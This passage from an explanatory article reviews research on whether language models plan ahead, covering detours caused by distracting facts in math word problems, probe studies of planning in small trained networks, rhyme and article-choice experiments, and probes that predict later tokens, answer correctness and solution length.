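| Llama-3.1-8B, all facts | 60.2 | 43.5 | 47.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, all facts | 43.7 | 32.4 | 34.4 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, derived facts | 71.8 | 50.3 | 63.0 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, derived facts | 57.3 | 40.1 | 51.5 | 46.2 |
| QwQ-32B, calculations | 77.1 | 63.8 | 72.2 | 63.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, calculations | 89.4 | 67.7 | 77.3 | 67.8 |

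An efficiency of 34.0 percent means a solution contains almost three facts for every one in the shortest proof. Llama's efficiency was also low for derived facts, so it was not just listing the premises first. True efficiency may be somewhat lower, because Llama's correct solutions left out about 15 percent of the facts in the shortest proof. Omitting facts shortens a solution, which raises its efficiency under this formula.

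The main efficiency analysis covers only two small models, Llama and Qwen2.5-Math. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 didn't follow the required style, so the researchers measured their efficiency with a cruder method that matches only arithmetic expressions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 67.8 percent, which means it made about one unnecessary calculation for every two necessary ones. It answered 97.6 percent of the same problems correctly.

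The fall from 89.4 to 67.8 percent is better evidence of distraction than either figure alone. Some of those extra calculations may have been checks, but there is no obvious reason for a model to check its work more often when the irrelevant facts mention the person or object in the question.

Revealing the answer didn't help the small models. When the task was to show that Yanick has 5 drones rather than to find how many he has, Llama's efficiency with no overlap fell from 60.2 to 45.3 percent. A solver working backward from the goal should do at least as well when it knows the number. Opedal and colleagues had expected the fall because word problems rarely take this form, so models have seen fewer examples of it. Their study combines all the steps of a solution, so it can't show whether detours happen mainly early on, as Aoki's results would suggest.

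### When word overlap is a good guide

Following words from the question is often sensible. In an example from Opedal and colleagues, the question asks how many parrots Eddie has, but the problem also includes irrelevant facts about keys, packets and crayons. Llama first worked out that Rahel has 122 keys, Winnah has 53 packets and Imogene has 151 crayons, and then turned to the parrots. It made seven calculations when four would have been enough, an efficiency of 57 percent for derived facts. The model relied too little on word overlap here, since simply preferring sentences containing the word "parrots" would have led it to the shortest proof.

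When the irrelevant chains share no words with the question, a model can avoid most of them without look-ahead by following the question's words. High efficiency in that column of the table may therefore come from the same heuristic that causes low efficiency in the last column. This makes the last column the better test of goal-directed steps.

The models also seemed to combine this heuristic with depth-first search, which follows one line of reasoning as far as it goes before starting another. Breadth-first search instead advances all the lines together. Opedal and colleagues compared the order of Llama's and Qwen2.5-Math's steps with both and found it closer to depth-first, though they describe this analysis as preliminary. A model that searches depth-first and makes a bad first choice may finish an entire irrelevant chain before it returns to the question.

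### Newer models and messier problems

Finished proofs by strong recent models show little sign of detours. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compared logic proofs by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and several others. On the 17 problems that all of them solved, most of the models found proofs of the same length for each problem, which suggests that they found the same proof. But problems that every model solved are likely to be easier. A finished proof also doesn't reveal the reasoning behind it, since a reasoning model can try many unhelpful steps in its chain of thought and then write up only the ones it needs.

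Near-perfect scores on tidy problems do not carry over to longer, messier inputs either. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant material to 11 existing tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, adding either a random document or a random chat history lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 84.4 to 72.0 percent. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.2 to 75.3 percent with the document and to 65.9 percent with the chat history. On competition mathematics, a random document lowered Gemini's accuracy from 87.7 to 81.3 percent, but that test has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems.

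Accuracy could fall much further when Lee and colleagues had a language model write distractors to resemble the question. On Musique, which requires combining facts from several documents, Gemini's accuracy fell from 87.3 to 37.4 percent. Such distractors may suggest a plausible wrong answer, whereas the premise about Judy's mother is true but unnecessary.

Random documents avoid that problem but test look-ahead poorly. They offer no tempting next step toward the answer, so a model that does worse when they are added is probably having trouble filtering its input rather than foreseeing where a step leads. These models date from 2025, and the losses may be smaller in the best models of late 2026.

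Small reasoning models still lose accuracy on math problems with distractors, which are closer to the apple problems. *DAGGER* (2026) reports losses of 14.2 to 19.9 percentage points for reasoning models on Bengali math problems. Ordinary models did worse, and the accuracy of one with 3 billion parameters fell from 53.7 to 13.0 percent. The reasoning models used about five times as many tokens as the ordinary ones. The most harmful distractors gave quantities for people or things related to the one in the question, like the premise about Judy's mother.

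More reasoning can also give a model more chances to bring irrelevant details into its solution. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) tested models on images containing such details and found that reasoning models generally mentioned them more often than the models they were built from. GPT-5 mentioned them much more often in its wrong answers than in its right ones. This correlation doesn't show that the details caused the errors, since a model might mention them more often on hard images because it has found no better evidence.

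### How training can settle on a heuristic

A model may keep a heuristic because it works well enough during training. Villani, Daniels and colleagues studied this in *Installing and Obstructing Heuristics* (2026) using the game Nim. In a simple version of the game, two players take turns removing one, two or three objects from a pile, and whoever takes the last object wins. The winning strategy is to leave a multiple of four. From 21 objects, a player should take one and leave 20. After each of the opponent's moves, the player can then take enough to make the two moves add up to four, and so will take the last object.

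A cruder rule, leaving an even number, works some of the time. From 22 objects, the only move that leaves an even number is to take two, which is correct. From 21 or 23, taking either one or three leaves an even number, but only one of these moves wins. A model that chose between them at random would, without learning the real strategy, find the winning move in two-thirds of the positions where one exists, compared with one-third for random play.

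Villani and colleagues found that a language model's performance can level off during training while it relies on an intermediate heuristic of this general kind. By changing which examples the model saw and in what order (the curriculum), they could implant a particular heuristic or help the model get past it.

Something similar may happen with word problems. Most textbook problems contain few irrelevant facts, so a model can usually pick the relevant ones by preferring sentences that contain the question's names, and training on such problems does little to teach it a better method. If so, training on problems where this preference fails should help. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that training with strong distractors improved performance even on problems unlike those in the training data. They also found that irrelevant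 facts harmed both the models' choice of reasoning path and their arithmetic.

Nim is no longer hard for current models. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports that GPT-5 nano, a small model, made the best move 97.9 percent of the time in a version with disguised rules. Most of the models tested usually recognized the disguised game as Nim, so they may have remembered the winning strategy. In the one-pile game, that strategy requires only the remainder after dividing the pile by four, so a model can follow it perfectly without looking ahead.

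## Can a model settle on a plan before it writes anything?

Training on ordinary word problems does little to discourage a shortcut that usually works. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, instead trained small networks from scratch on artificial word problems whose solutions contained only necessary steps. Their model almost never included an unnecessary step, and before it wrote the first one, a probe could recover nearly all the quantities the solution needed. This is the strongest evidence that a language model can plan a whole solution in advance. The evidence from general-purpose models concerns much smaller plans, such as choosing a rhyme before writing the rest of the line.

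### Training on nothing but shortest solutions

Nobody can be sure which problems a model trained on internet text has already seen, so Ye and colleagues wrote a program to generate their own problems. Their main network was a version of GPT-2 with 12 layers and about 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained it on about 51 million passages, each filled with problems and their solutions.

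Behind every problem is a dependency graph, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to the quantities that depend on it. A small example has three quantities:

- X = 3 + 2
- E = 3 + X
- Y = X + 2

The question asks for Y. E and Y both depend on X, so arrows lead from X to each of them. The shortest solution has two steps, X = 5 and Y = 7. A solver can calculate E after X but never needs it, as with the apples of Judy's mother.

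The real problems are larger and harder to follow. In one, the solver must find how many backpacks a school called Central High has. The text defines the number of film studios at the school and the number of backpacks of each of two kinds in each studio, mostly in terms of other quantities. No sentence defines the total number of backpacks per studio, so the solver has to add up the two kinds. The text also includes irrelevant sentences about another school, Riverview High, and all the sentences come in random order. To keep the arithmetic easy, numbers wrap around at 23, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12, so 17 + 13 is 7.

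Ye and colleagues trained one model on problems that needed up to 15 arithmetic operations and another on problems that needed up to 21. They tested both only on problems whose solution template, roughly the sequence of calculations without the names and numbers, did not appear in training. They counted a solution only if every step was correct. Each model solved more than 99 percent of the problems at its longest training length. The second model also solved 84 percent of the problems that needed 32 operations, eleven more than any problem in its training.

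A model could reach these scores by calculating everything it can until it finds the answer, which Ye and colleagues call level-0 reasoning, or by calculating only what the question requires, which they call level-1. Their models used level-1 reasoning. Correct solutions contained an average of 0.00 unnecessary quantities, even on problems longer than those in training.

The researchers then kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity, so a fact needed for the original question might now be irrelevant. On the hardest of these problems, the model calculated an average of 0.44 unnecessary quantities per correct solution, which is still very few when a problem can state as many as 28 quantities.

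### A list of what the answer needs

To avoid every detour, a model has to distinguish the quantities it needs from the rest. Ye and colleagues tested whether it does so before it starts writing. They cut the text off after the question and added the name of one quantity between two special markers. A probe then had to predict whether the answer depended on that quantity, using the last layer's hidden state at the second marker. They kept the network frozen except for a small adjustment to its input layer that let it handle the markers. The same procedure worked less well on an untrained network, so the probe was not simply solving the problems itself.

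The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent for the model trained on the harder problems.

| Quantities tested | 21 operations | 32 operations |
|---|---|---|
| All, original question | 99.6 | 95.5 |
| All, re-asked question | 89.6 | 92.0 |
| Only unnecessary ones that the model went on to calculate, re-asked question | 20.5 | 23.6 |

The last row shows that when the model calculated something unnecessary, the probe had usually marked that quantity as necessary before the solution began. Many unnecessary calculations therefore seem to come from errors in the plan rather than slips during writing.

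Most of the probe's mistakes, however, probably did not lead the model to compute an unnecessary quantity. At an error rate of 8 percent, the probe would make two mistakes on a problem with 25 quantities, but the model computed fewer than one unnecessary quantity in every two solutions. Putting the question before the problem raised the probe's accuracy on the longest re-asked problems from 92.0 to 97.2 percent, but the number of unnecessary quantities per solution fell only from 0.44 to 0.42. Ye and colleagues also did not alter the hidden states to see whether the model would then write different steps. The probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, and the match with wasted steps makes it likely, though not certain, that the model uses it.

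This kind of plan lists the quantities needed for the answer, in no fixed order. Once the model has the list, it needs little further look-ahead. It can calculate any listed quantity whose inputs it already has, and each one brings it a step closer to the answer. Ye and colleagues applied another probe between solution steps to detect which quantities were both needed and ready to calculate. In most tests, the probe found more than 90 percent of them.

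The network also works out relations that the question doesn't require. At the end of the problem text, before the question appeared, a probe could predict with about 99 percent accuracy whether one quantity depended on another, including for pairs that turned out to be irrelevant. Ye and colleagues found this surprising because no solution in the training data requires these extra relations. But when the question comes last, working out the dependencies in advance lets the network quickly mark the ones that matter once it reads the question. This looks like pre-caching, in which a model computes something now that helps only with later tokens.

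### Deeper networks plan further back

Planning further back from the question seems to require more layers. Ye and colleagues attached the probe for needed quantities to every layer of a 20-layer network and sorted the results by each quantity's distance from the one in the question, up to eight links. The probe identified nearby quantities well at early layers, and at later layers it also identified distant ones well.

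This pattern suggests a backward search that proceeds through the layers. In the apple problem with Walter, an early layer would mark Judy's number as needed. A later layer would mark Walter's because Judy's depends on it, and an even later one would mark Peggy's.

Depth also affected how many problems the networks solved. The table gives the average percentage solved across 26 sets of test problems, many of them longer than any in training. The larger network in each row has about twice as many parameters as the smaller one.

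| Layers | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.2 | 68.6 |
| 8 | 90.3 | 91.3 |
| 12 | 91.9 | 92.1 |
| 16 | 92.5 | 95.0 |
| 20 | 94.0 | 94.7 |

Four layers were too few, and making them wider didn't help. With the question at the end, the larger 4-layer network, which has hidden states of 1,920 numbers, solved only 27.3 percent of the problems with 32 operations. The smaller 20-layer network, which has hidden states of 576 numbers, solved 87.4 percent with about half as many parameters. Most of the improvement came between four and eight layers.

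These results don't mean that every step of planning needs its own layer. Ye and colleagues point out that a single layer might handle several steps with some loss of accuracy. A model that wrote down its backward search would also need fewer layers.

### Is a short solution proof of a plan?

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) retrained the 12-layer model and concluded that short solutions are weaker evidence of planning than they seem. When the training solutions contained correct but unnecessary steps, the model wrote unnecessary steps too, so the original model's tendency to omit them came from its training data.

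They also re-asked problems with a new question and found that the model still did calculations left over from the original one. This may be because the text of a problem contains clues to its original question. The generator first builds the quantities that the question needs and then adds the irrelevant ones, which may leave recognizable patterns in how the quantities depend on one another. A model could use these patterns to guess what to calculate without working backward from the question. The fall in the probe's accuracy from 99.6 to 89.6 percent on re-asked problems would fit this explanation.

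But a habit of brevity can't produce short solutions by itself, because a model must also identify which steps in a new problem are unnecessary. Ye's model identified most of them correctly, even after the question changed. It may have done this partly by tracing dependencies and partly by recognizing how the generator builds problems.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on problems paired with solutions to unrelated problems. These models wrote solutions unrelated to the question, but their final answers were right for nearly every problem with up to four operations and for 82 to 96 percent of those with five to seven. At 15 operations, accuracy was only 20 percent, and always answering zero would score about 15 percent. So a network can solve short problems without writing any relevant steps, although writing the irrelevant text does give it extra forward passes. On long problems,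 even a model with a good plan has to write down intermediate results that it can build on.

### Why general models can still take detours

These small models appear to choose useful steps while the answer is still far away, which Aoki and colleagues found general models do badly. One likely reason is that Ye's models were trained on tens of millions of problems of the same kind, whereas Aoki's were given four solved examples in a prompt.

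During training, the network has to predict the name of the next quantity at each step of a solution. Predicting an unnecessary quantity is always wrong, so training favors telling necessary quantities from unnecessary ones. Four examples in a prompt show a general model the same style but don't change its weights, so it has to rely on what it learned from ordinary text, where solutions are not always as short as possible.

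Ye and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they gave their problems to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o in 2024. They simplified the wording, made the arithmetic wrap around at 5 and supplied five solved examples. GPT-4 Turbo performed close to chance on problems with 9 or more operations, and GPT-4o on those with 11 or more. Both models failed mostly by calculating unnecessary quantities or trying to calculate quantities before their inputs were available. The test had only 30 problems at each length, and both models are now old, but the results show that a much larger general model can lack a skill that a tiny specialized one has.

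The 2024 finding therefore seems to describe what general models had learned rather than a limit of this kind of network. The experiment that included unnecessary steps in the training data supports this reading, since the same network took detours or avoided them depending on its data.

Ye's problems contain many irrelevant sentences, but the researchers did not pair each useful step with a distractor that matches a surface cue. An important remaining test is to use such pairs to measure r, the share of choices that go to the distractor rather than the useful premise, in Ye's model at different distances from the answer. If r stayed near zero at every distance, the right training would be enough to remove the pattern that Aoki and colleagues found.

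### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

General-purpose models do prepare for some later words. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

A model could improvise this line, looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the end, or it could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that leads there. To find out which, the researchers built a replacement for parts of the model out of 30 million features, units that often respond to a single recognizable concept. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

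The researchers then changed these features in the original model. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model prepare for "habit" instead. When they also added a feature for "green", the ending changed only if they intervened at the line break.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model instead wrote a transition suited to "habit". The plan therefore covered most of a line, although a line of verse is much shorter than a long chain of reasoning.

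In 25 randomly chosen poems, the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with the added word in 70 percent of cases. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." This line leads naturally to its last word but no longer rhymes with the first. The 70 percent figure measures how well the model can use a plan that researchers supply, not how often it makes its own.

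The researchers found features for a planned word, without adding any themselves, in about half of the poems they examined. That is a better guide to how often the model plans. In the other poems, the model may have had no plan, or the method may have missed it. The researchers say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The rabbit example shows that the model can plan a line around its last word, but it provides little evidence of how regularly the model does so.

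### What counts as planning: "an accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* defines latent planning using the idea behind the rabbit experiment. Like *What's the plan?*, the paper sets two conditions. The model's internal representation of a future word or concept must cause the model to write that word or concept at some point after the next token. The representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word or concept.

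The second condition excludes cases in which a model merely has the answer early. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word is "is" regardless of the capital, so the early answer doesn't shape the words before it.

Both conditions concern causes, so a successful probe is not enough to show that a model meets them. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but continuing this sequence requires no plan. Hanna and Ameisen also tested a more realistic case, in which models had to introduce an animal in the next sentence of a story. In some models, a probe could often predict the animal from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. But when the researchers replaced those hidden states with ones from a prompt that led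 to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10 percent of the time.

The researchers' simplest test of planning is the choice between "a" and "an". A model has to continue the text "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" only because the next word will be "accountant". They tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. A model that always wrote "a" would be right for 77 percent of the descriptions, so the revealing cases are those that require "an".

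The two smallest models always chose "a". Results improved with size, and the 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" more than 80 percent of the time. A related test suggests that the smaller models' errors were not caused by an inability to work out the answer. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left", they could work out that one dog remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. These activated other features that favor "an", which raised the probability of writing it. To test whether the "accountant" features mattered, the researchers set them to zero in cases the model had got right, and the probability of "an" fell. In cases a model had got wrong, they multiplied the same kind of features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. Boosting randomly chosen features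 did not help.

Neither intervention had much effect when the right article was "a", presumably because a model can choose the more common article without a plan. Boosting the features helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests they had an early version of the same mechanism.

The plan seems to work largely through intermediate features that select an article. Alternatively, "accountant" features could favor "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. To test this, the researchers changed the planning features but held all other features fixed, and the effect was much weaker.

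The mechanism did not extend to every similar task. Results for "is" and "are" resembled those for "a" and "an", but in Spanish the models often chose wrongly between "el" and "la". Few planning features were active in the Spanish task, and changing them had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn separate planning mechanisms for different tasks, starting with the common and important tasks.

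In *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, an online discussion of the rhyme study, one of the study's researchers gave a similar example. If a model is asked who studies the stars and answers "An astronomer", it has to anticipate a word that begins with a vowel before it writes "An". Training to predict the next word rewards this because "An" is the next word at that point. This is planning by the causal definition, but the model looks only one word past the article.

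### How far ahead models plan in a couplet

Couplets allow longer plans. Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen3 models complete couplets from 985 opening lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model found an exact rhyme about 60 percent of the time. At the end of the first line, the researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for another. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, which satisfies the first condition for planning.

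To test the second condition, that the model writes toward the rhyme, the researchers removed the last word of each new line and asked the model to fill it in while still steering it toward the new rhyme. They did the same with the original lines. If the new lines had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after them than after the original lines. The success rates were similar, so even the largest models showed little sign of writing toward the rhyme.

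This test may miss weak preparation, though. The researchers steered the model toward the new rhyme in both cases, and the steering could outweigh a smaller influence from the words in the middle of the line.

*What's the plan?* describes a test that isolates those words by removing the first line and the last word of the second, so the model no longer sees what it has to rhyme with. Given "And stood for years, enduring every", for example, a model might still produce "trick", which rhymes with "brick" in the missing line. All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance would predict, which suggests that the middle words had helped set it up.

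The two studies may seem to disagree because of where in the line the rhyme has its effect. When the researchers steered Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, toward a different rhyme, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light," with the first two words unchanged. Two parts of the model's attention mechanism were mostly responsible for bringing in the rhyme, and they usually affected word choice toward the end of the line. A rhyme can therefore shape the last few words before it without determining the whole line, and a test of the whole line may easily miss this effect.

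A model also doesn't need to have a plan in place at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, probes could detect the coming rhyme at that point in the largest Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. But replacing the hidden state there changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63 percent of completions. The 63 percent figure comes from five pairs of prompts and has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

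Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B instead kept relying on the last word of the first line. Information about the rhyme was present at the line break, but the models did not appear to use it. On ordinary text, the probes became less accurate the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

Hanna and Ameisen found some short-range plans in the larger Qwen3 models. In a minority of couplets, features for a word became active slightly before the model wrote it, as when "night" features became active before "in the night." The researchers boosted such features while models continued simple stories, then counted how often the model used the word, stayed coherent and led up to the word suitably, as in "had a recurring dream."

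Even the 14-billion-parameter model did all three in only about 10 percent of cases. The result depends on how strongly the researchers boosted the features, and it doesn't show how often the model plans unaided. This kind of planning increased with size among the Qwen3 models, so much larger models may do more of it.

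## What do a model's internal states show about steps it has not yet written?

The rhyme experiments tested for one planned word, but researchers can train probes to predict almost any property of the text to come. Studies from 2023 to 2025 used early hidden states to predict later words, the length of a solution and whether its answer would be right. In 2026, Xu and colleagues found that hidden states mostly support the immediate next move. These findings seem to conflict, in large part because the probes had to predict different things. A hidden state can reflect that a problem is hard, or that it calls for a long solution, before the model has worked out any steps.

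### Forecasts from early hidden states

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much information a single hidden state contains about later tokens in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For example, GPT-J follows "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New". To test whether the hidden state at "in" also contains information about "York", they copied that state into a run on a different prompt, which they had trained to bring out later tokens. They then supplied "New" and checked whether the model continued with "York".

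The best version predicted the token after next correctly more than 48 percent of the time, compared with 20.1 percent for a baseline that uses only how often tokens follow one another. For names several tokens long, accuracy was 44 percent for the token after next and 37 percent two tokens later. Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favors predictable text. Much of what the method detects is the model finishing a familiar phrase. It found the token after next 95 percent of the time when the model gave the next token a probability above 90 percent, but only 26 percent of the time when that probability was below 30 percent.

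Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked much further ahead. They used the hidden states for the prompt to predict six properties of the whole response:

- its length
- the number of reasoning steps in a math solution
- the animal that a story introduces
- the option the model picks in a multiple-choice question after explaining its choice
- whether its answer to an exam question is right
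- whether it correctly accepts or rejects a factual statement

The researchers tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base models. The probes did better than chance on all six properties, even when trained on one dataset and tested on another. For response length and story animals, they also worked better on larger models from the same family. The models themselves did far worse than the probes when asked to estimate the length of an answer before writing it.

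The probes for animals and correct answers became less accurate in the middle of a response and recovered toward the end, whereas a plan that guides the writing should stay available throughout. The overall scores may also overstate how well the probes can predict from the prompt alone. Dong and colleagues enlarged their data with responses cut off a few tokens before the animal, the answer or the end, and the test data seem to include these easier cases.

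Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, focused on predicting whether a chain of thought will end in the right answer. They balanced their data so that guessing would score 50 percent. To measure how much a question's wording reveals about the outcome, they also trained BERT, an older language model, to make the same prediction from the text alone. The table gives accuracy in percent.

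| Model and problems | BERT, before writing | Probe, before writing | Probe, after the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, algebra | 53.5 | 60.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, olympiad | 69.1 | 76.4 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school exams | 66.2 | 69.1 | 70.9 |
| Mistral-7B, algebra | 60.1 | 64.7 | 80.2 |
| Mistral-7B, olympiad | 68.8 | 71.8 | 75.9 |
| Mistral-7B, school exams | 65.5 | 67.1 | 71.4 |

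The probe on hidden states from before the model wrote anything predicted success better than BERT in every row, so those states probably contain something that BERT could not get from the words. But the advantage was never more than 7.3 percentage points, and with 1,000 test problems the smallest, 1.6 points, could be chance. In five of the six rows, BERT alone achieved more than two-thirds of the probe's improvement over guessing. Predicting success also doesn't require knowing the answer, just as a teacher who hasn't solved a problem can often tell that a pupil will get it wrong.

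Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, both read and changed the models' hidden states. They tested reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. A linear probe on the hidden states at the marker that opens the chain of thought predicted how many tokens the model would write. In one model, the correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.84, which accounts for about 71 percent of the variation. Correlations above 0.8 appeared across a range of model sizes.

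They then averaged the hidden states for each difficulty level. Moving from the easiest level to any harder one shifted the average in almost the same direction, and the shift was larger for harder problems. When the researchers subtracted this direction from the hidden states, chains of thought became shorter and accuracy generally fell. Adding it made the chains longer and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, from 50.4 to 55.0 percent.

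This is better evidence than a probe alone because it shows that the direction affects what the model writes. But the direction is derived from differences in difficulty, and it acts largely by changing the probability of the marker that ends the chain of thought. It therefore mainly controls how soon the model stops, which requires an estimate of the problem's difficulty but not a list of the steps that will solve it.

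### Testing for a more exact plan

Xu and colleagues looked for more exact foresight in 12 tasks. Three of these, Parity, Cycle and Subsum, require a fixed procedure. In Subsum, the model must give the last digit of the largest sum it can make from a list without using two neighboring numbers. Five other tasks involve mathematics or logic, and four mainly test knowledge or reading. Every task has a small set of possible answers because the researchers made the open-ended math problems multiple-choice.

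The researchers tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The trained model solved 98.3 percent of the Parity problems, and Qwen3-32B solved 80.9 percent. The trained model's chains of thought were about an eighth as long as Qwen3-32B's, averaged over all 12 tasks. The researchers treat its foresight as an upper bound because its solutions were short and regular.

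The probe works in four steps:

1. The model solves a problem, and the researchers save its hidden states along the chain of thought.
2. The probe, a small trained network, compresses a hidden state of several thousand numbers to 256 and expands it again.
3. To predict a word or an answer, it passes the result through the model's own output layer, which gives every token a probability.
4. The researchers compare the prediction with what the model went on to write.

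Each combination of target and layer has its own probe. The probes for upcoming tokens also receive a number from 1 to 8 that sets how far ahead they predict. The probes for the final answer predict one of 20 answer tokens. The probes for the total length of the chain of thought produce one number, using a simple formula in place of the output layer.

The result is clearest for the parity task, in which the model goes through a sequence digit by digit, counts how often a particular digit occurs, and then states whether the count is even or odd. The table shows the probability that the probe assigned to the final answer at the end of the count. Guessing would give 0.5.

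| Point in the chain of thought | Trained 7B model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| After the fourth-last digit | 0.49 | – |
| After the third-last digit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| After the second-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| After the last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Highest value once the count is complete | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The probe could predict the answer only after the model had counted the last digit. One digit earlier, the probe did no better than guessing, although the whole sequence was in the prompt. The running count at that point is little help because the last digit is about as likely to change the answer as not. The target digit makes up 18 of the 41 digits in one of the paper's examples and 9 of 14 in another. If the hidden state had encoded the count even one digit ahead, the probe would have scored much better.

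The results for Cycle were similar. The model follows links from one point to the next, for 31 steps in one example. The answer became readable from its internal states only after the model had written a complete path or loop.

Probes also predicted upcoming tokens well only a short way ahead. For the trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and less often further ahead. The probe stayed accurate further ahead on Parity and Cycle, whose solutions repeat a regular pattern, but a probe can predict the next line of a pattern without information about where the solution will end. For Qwen3-32B, accuracy was much lower on every task. These results don't contradict those of Pal and colleagues, who also looked only a few tokens ahead.

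### Early guesses on knowledge questions

Xu and colleagues did find early signs of the answer on questions that depend mainly on knowledge. They used CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday facts, and MMLU, which has exam questions from 57 subjects. On both, the answer probe's accuracy rose soon after Qwen3-32B began writing, whereas on Parity it stayed flat.

By the researchers' strictest standard for the main comparison, the probe strongly favored one answer within the first five tokens on 16.2 percent of CommonsenseQA questions and 12.4 percent of MMLU questions, the easier knowledge benchmarks. It did so on 1.2 percent of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA and never on Parity.

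On almost every task, these early guesses were also less accurate than the answers Qwen3-32B gave without a chain of thought. Without one, the model answered 77.6 percent of CommonsenseQA questions and 78.8 percent of MMLU questions correctly. With one, it reached 82.3 and 91.4 percent. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early guesses reflect a rough impression based on familiar patterns rather than reasoning the model has already completed.

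The comparison with direct answers supports this, but the low early accuracy could mean either that the hidden states contain only a rough guess or that the probe fails to recover everything in them. A model that is about to write a long explanation also has less need to determine the answer at the first token than one that must answer immediately. The low accuracy therefore shows what the model normally makes available at that point, which may be less than it could work out.

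### How the length of a problem can mislead a probe

A probe on the trained model's early hidden states predicted the total length of the model's solutions well on Parity and Subsum. The probe may just be detecting the length of the input, which is a simpler explanation than planning. The list is in the prompt, and a solution that goes through it item by item is about as long as the list.

This clue is missing in the Cycle task, where two problems with the same number of links can need solutions of very different lengths, depending on how far apart the two points are along the loop. The probe predicted length poorly on Cycle and was also unreliable on most other tasks. Xu and colleagues argue that if the model had a general view of its coming solution, the probe should have been able to predict length on all of them.

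Input length can't fully explain the results of Sheng and colleagues, because adding their direction to the model's activations changed the length of the solution while the prompt stayed the same. But the correlation of 0.84 comes from problems that range from easy to very hard. If hard problems usually need long solutions, a probe that detects only difficulty will do well across the whole set, even if it can't predict which of two equally hard problems will have the longer solution. Measuring the correlation within each difficulty level would show whether the probe predicts length beyond what difficulty explains.

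In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025, revised 2026) tested whether hidden states show how much of a chain of thought is complete. They collected solutions to about 25,000 math questions from each of three small reasoning models, divided each solution into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to identify which part a token came from. The best probe, on Qwen3-4B, was right 35.9 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing, and its average error was 1.1 parts.

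On solutions longer than 16,000 tokens, which the researchers had left out of training, the probe's accuracy fell to 21.2 percent and its average error rose to 2.0 parts. Always guessing the fifth part would give an average error of 2.5, so the probe did only a little better than that.

As Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues point out, the probe's predictions may partly reflect how many tokens the model has already written. If most solutions have about 5,000 tokens, token 4,500 is probably near the end, regardless of what the model has worked out. This would also explain the probe's poor results on unusually long solutions, where token 4,500 is much further from the end.

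The researchers also trained the models to write progress estimates into their chains of thought. Qwen3-4B's estimates on math problems were off by an average of 16 percentage points, compared with 25 for a model that always estimated 50 percent. Some error is unavoidable, because a model that samples its words can finish the same partial solution in few words or many. When the researchers let models continue from the same point several times, the remaining length varied, though it varied least for Qwen3-4B. There may be no single correct value for a probe to find until the model has written the rest.

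### What a successful or failed probe can prove

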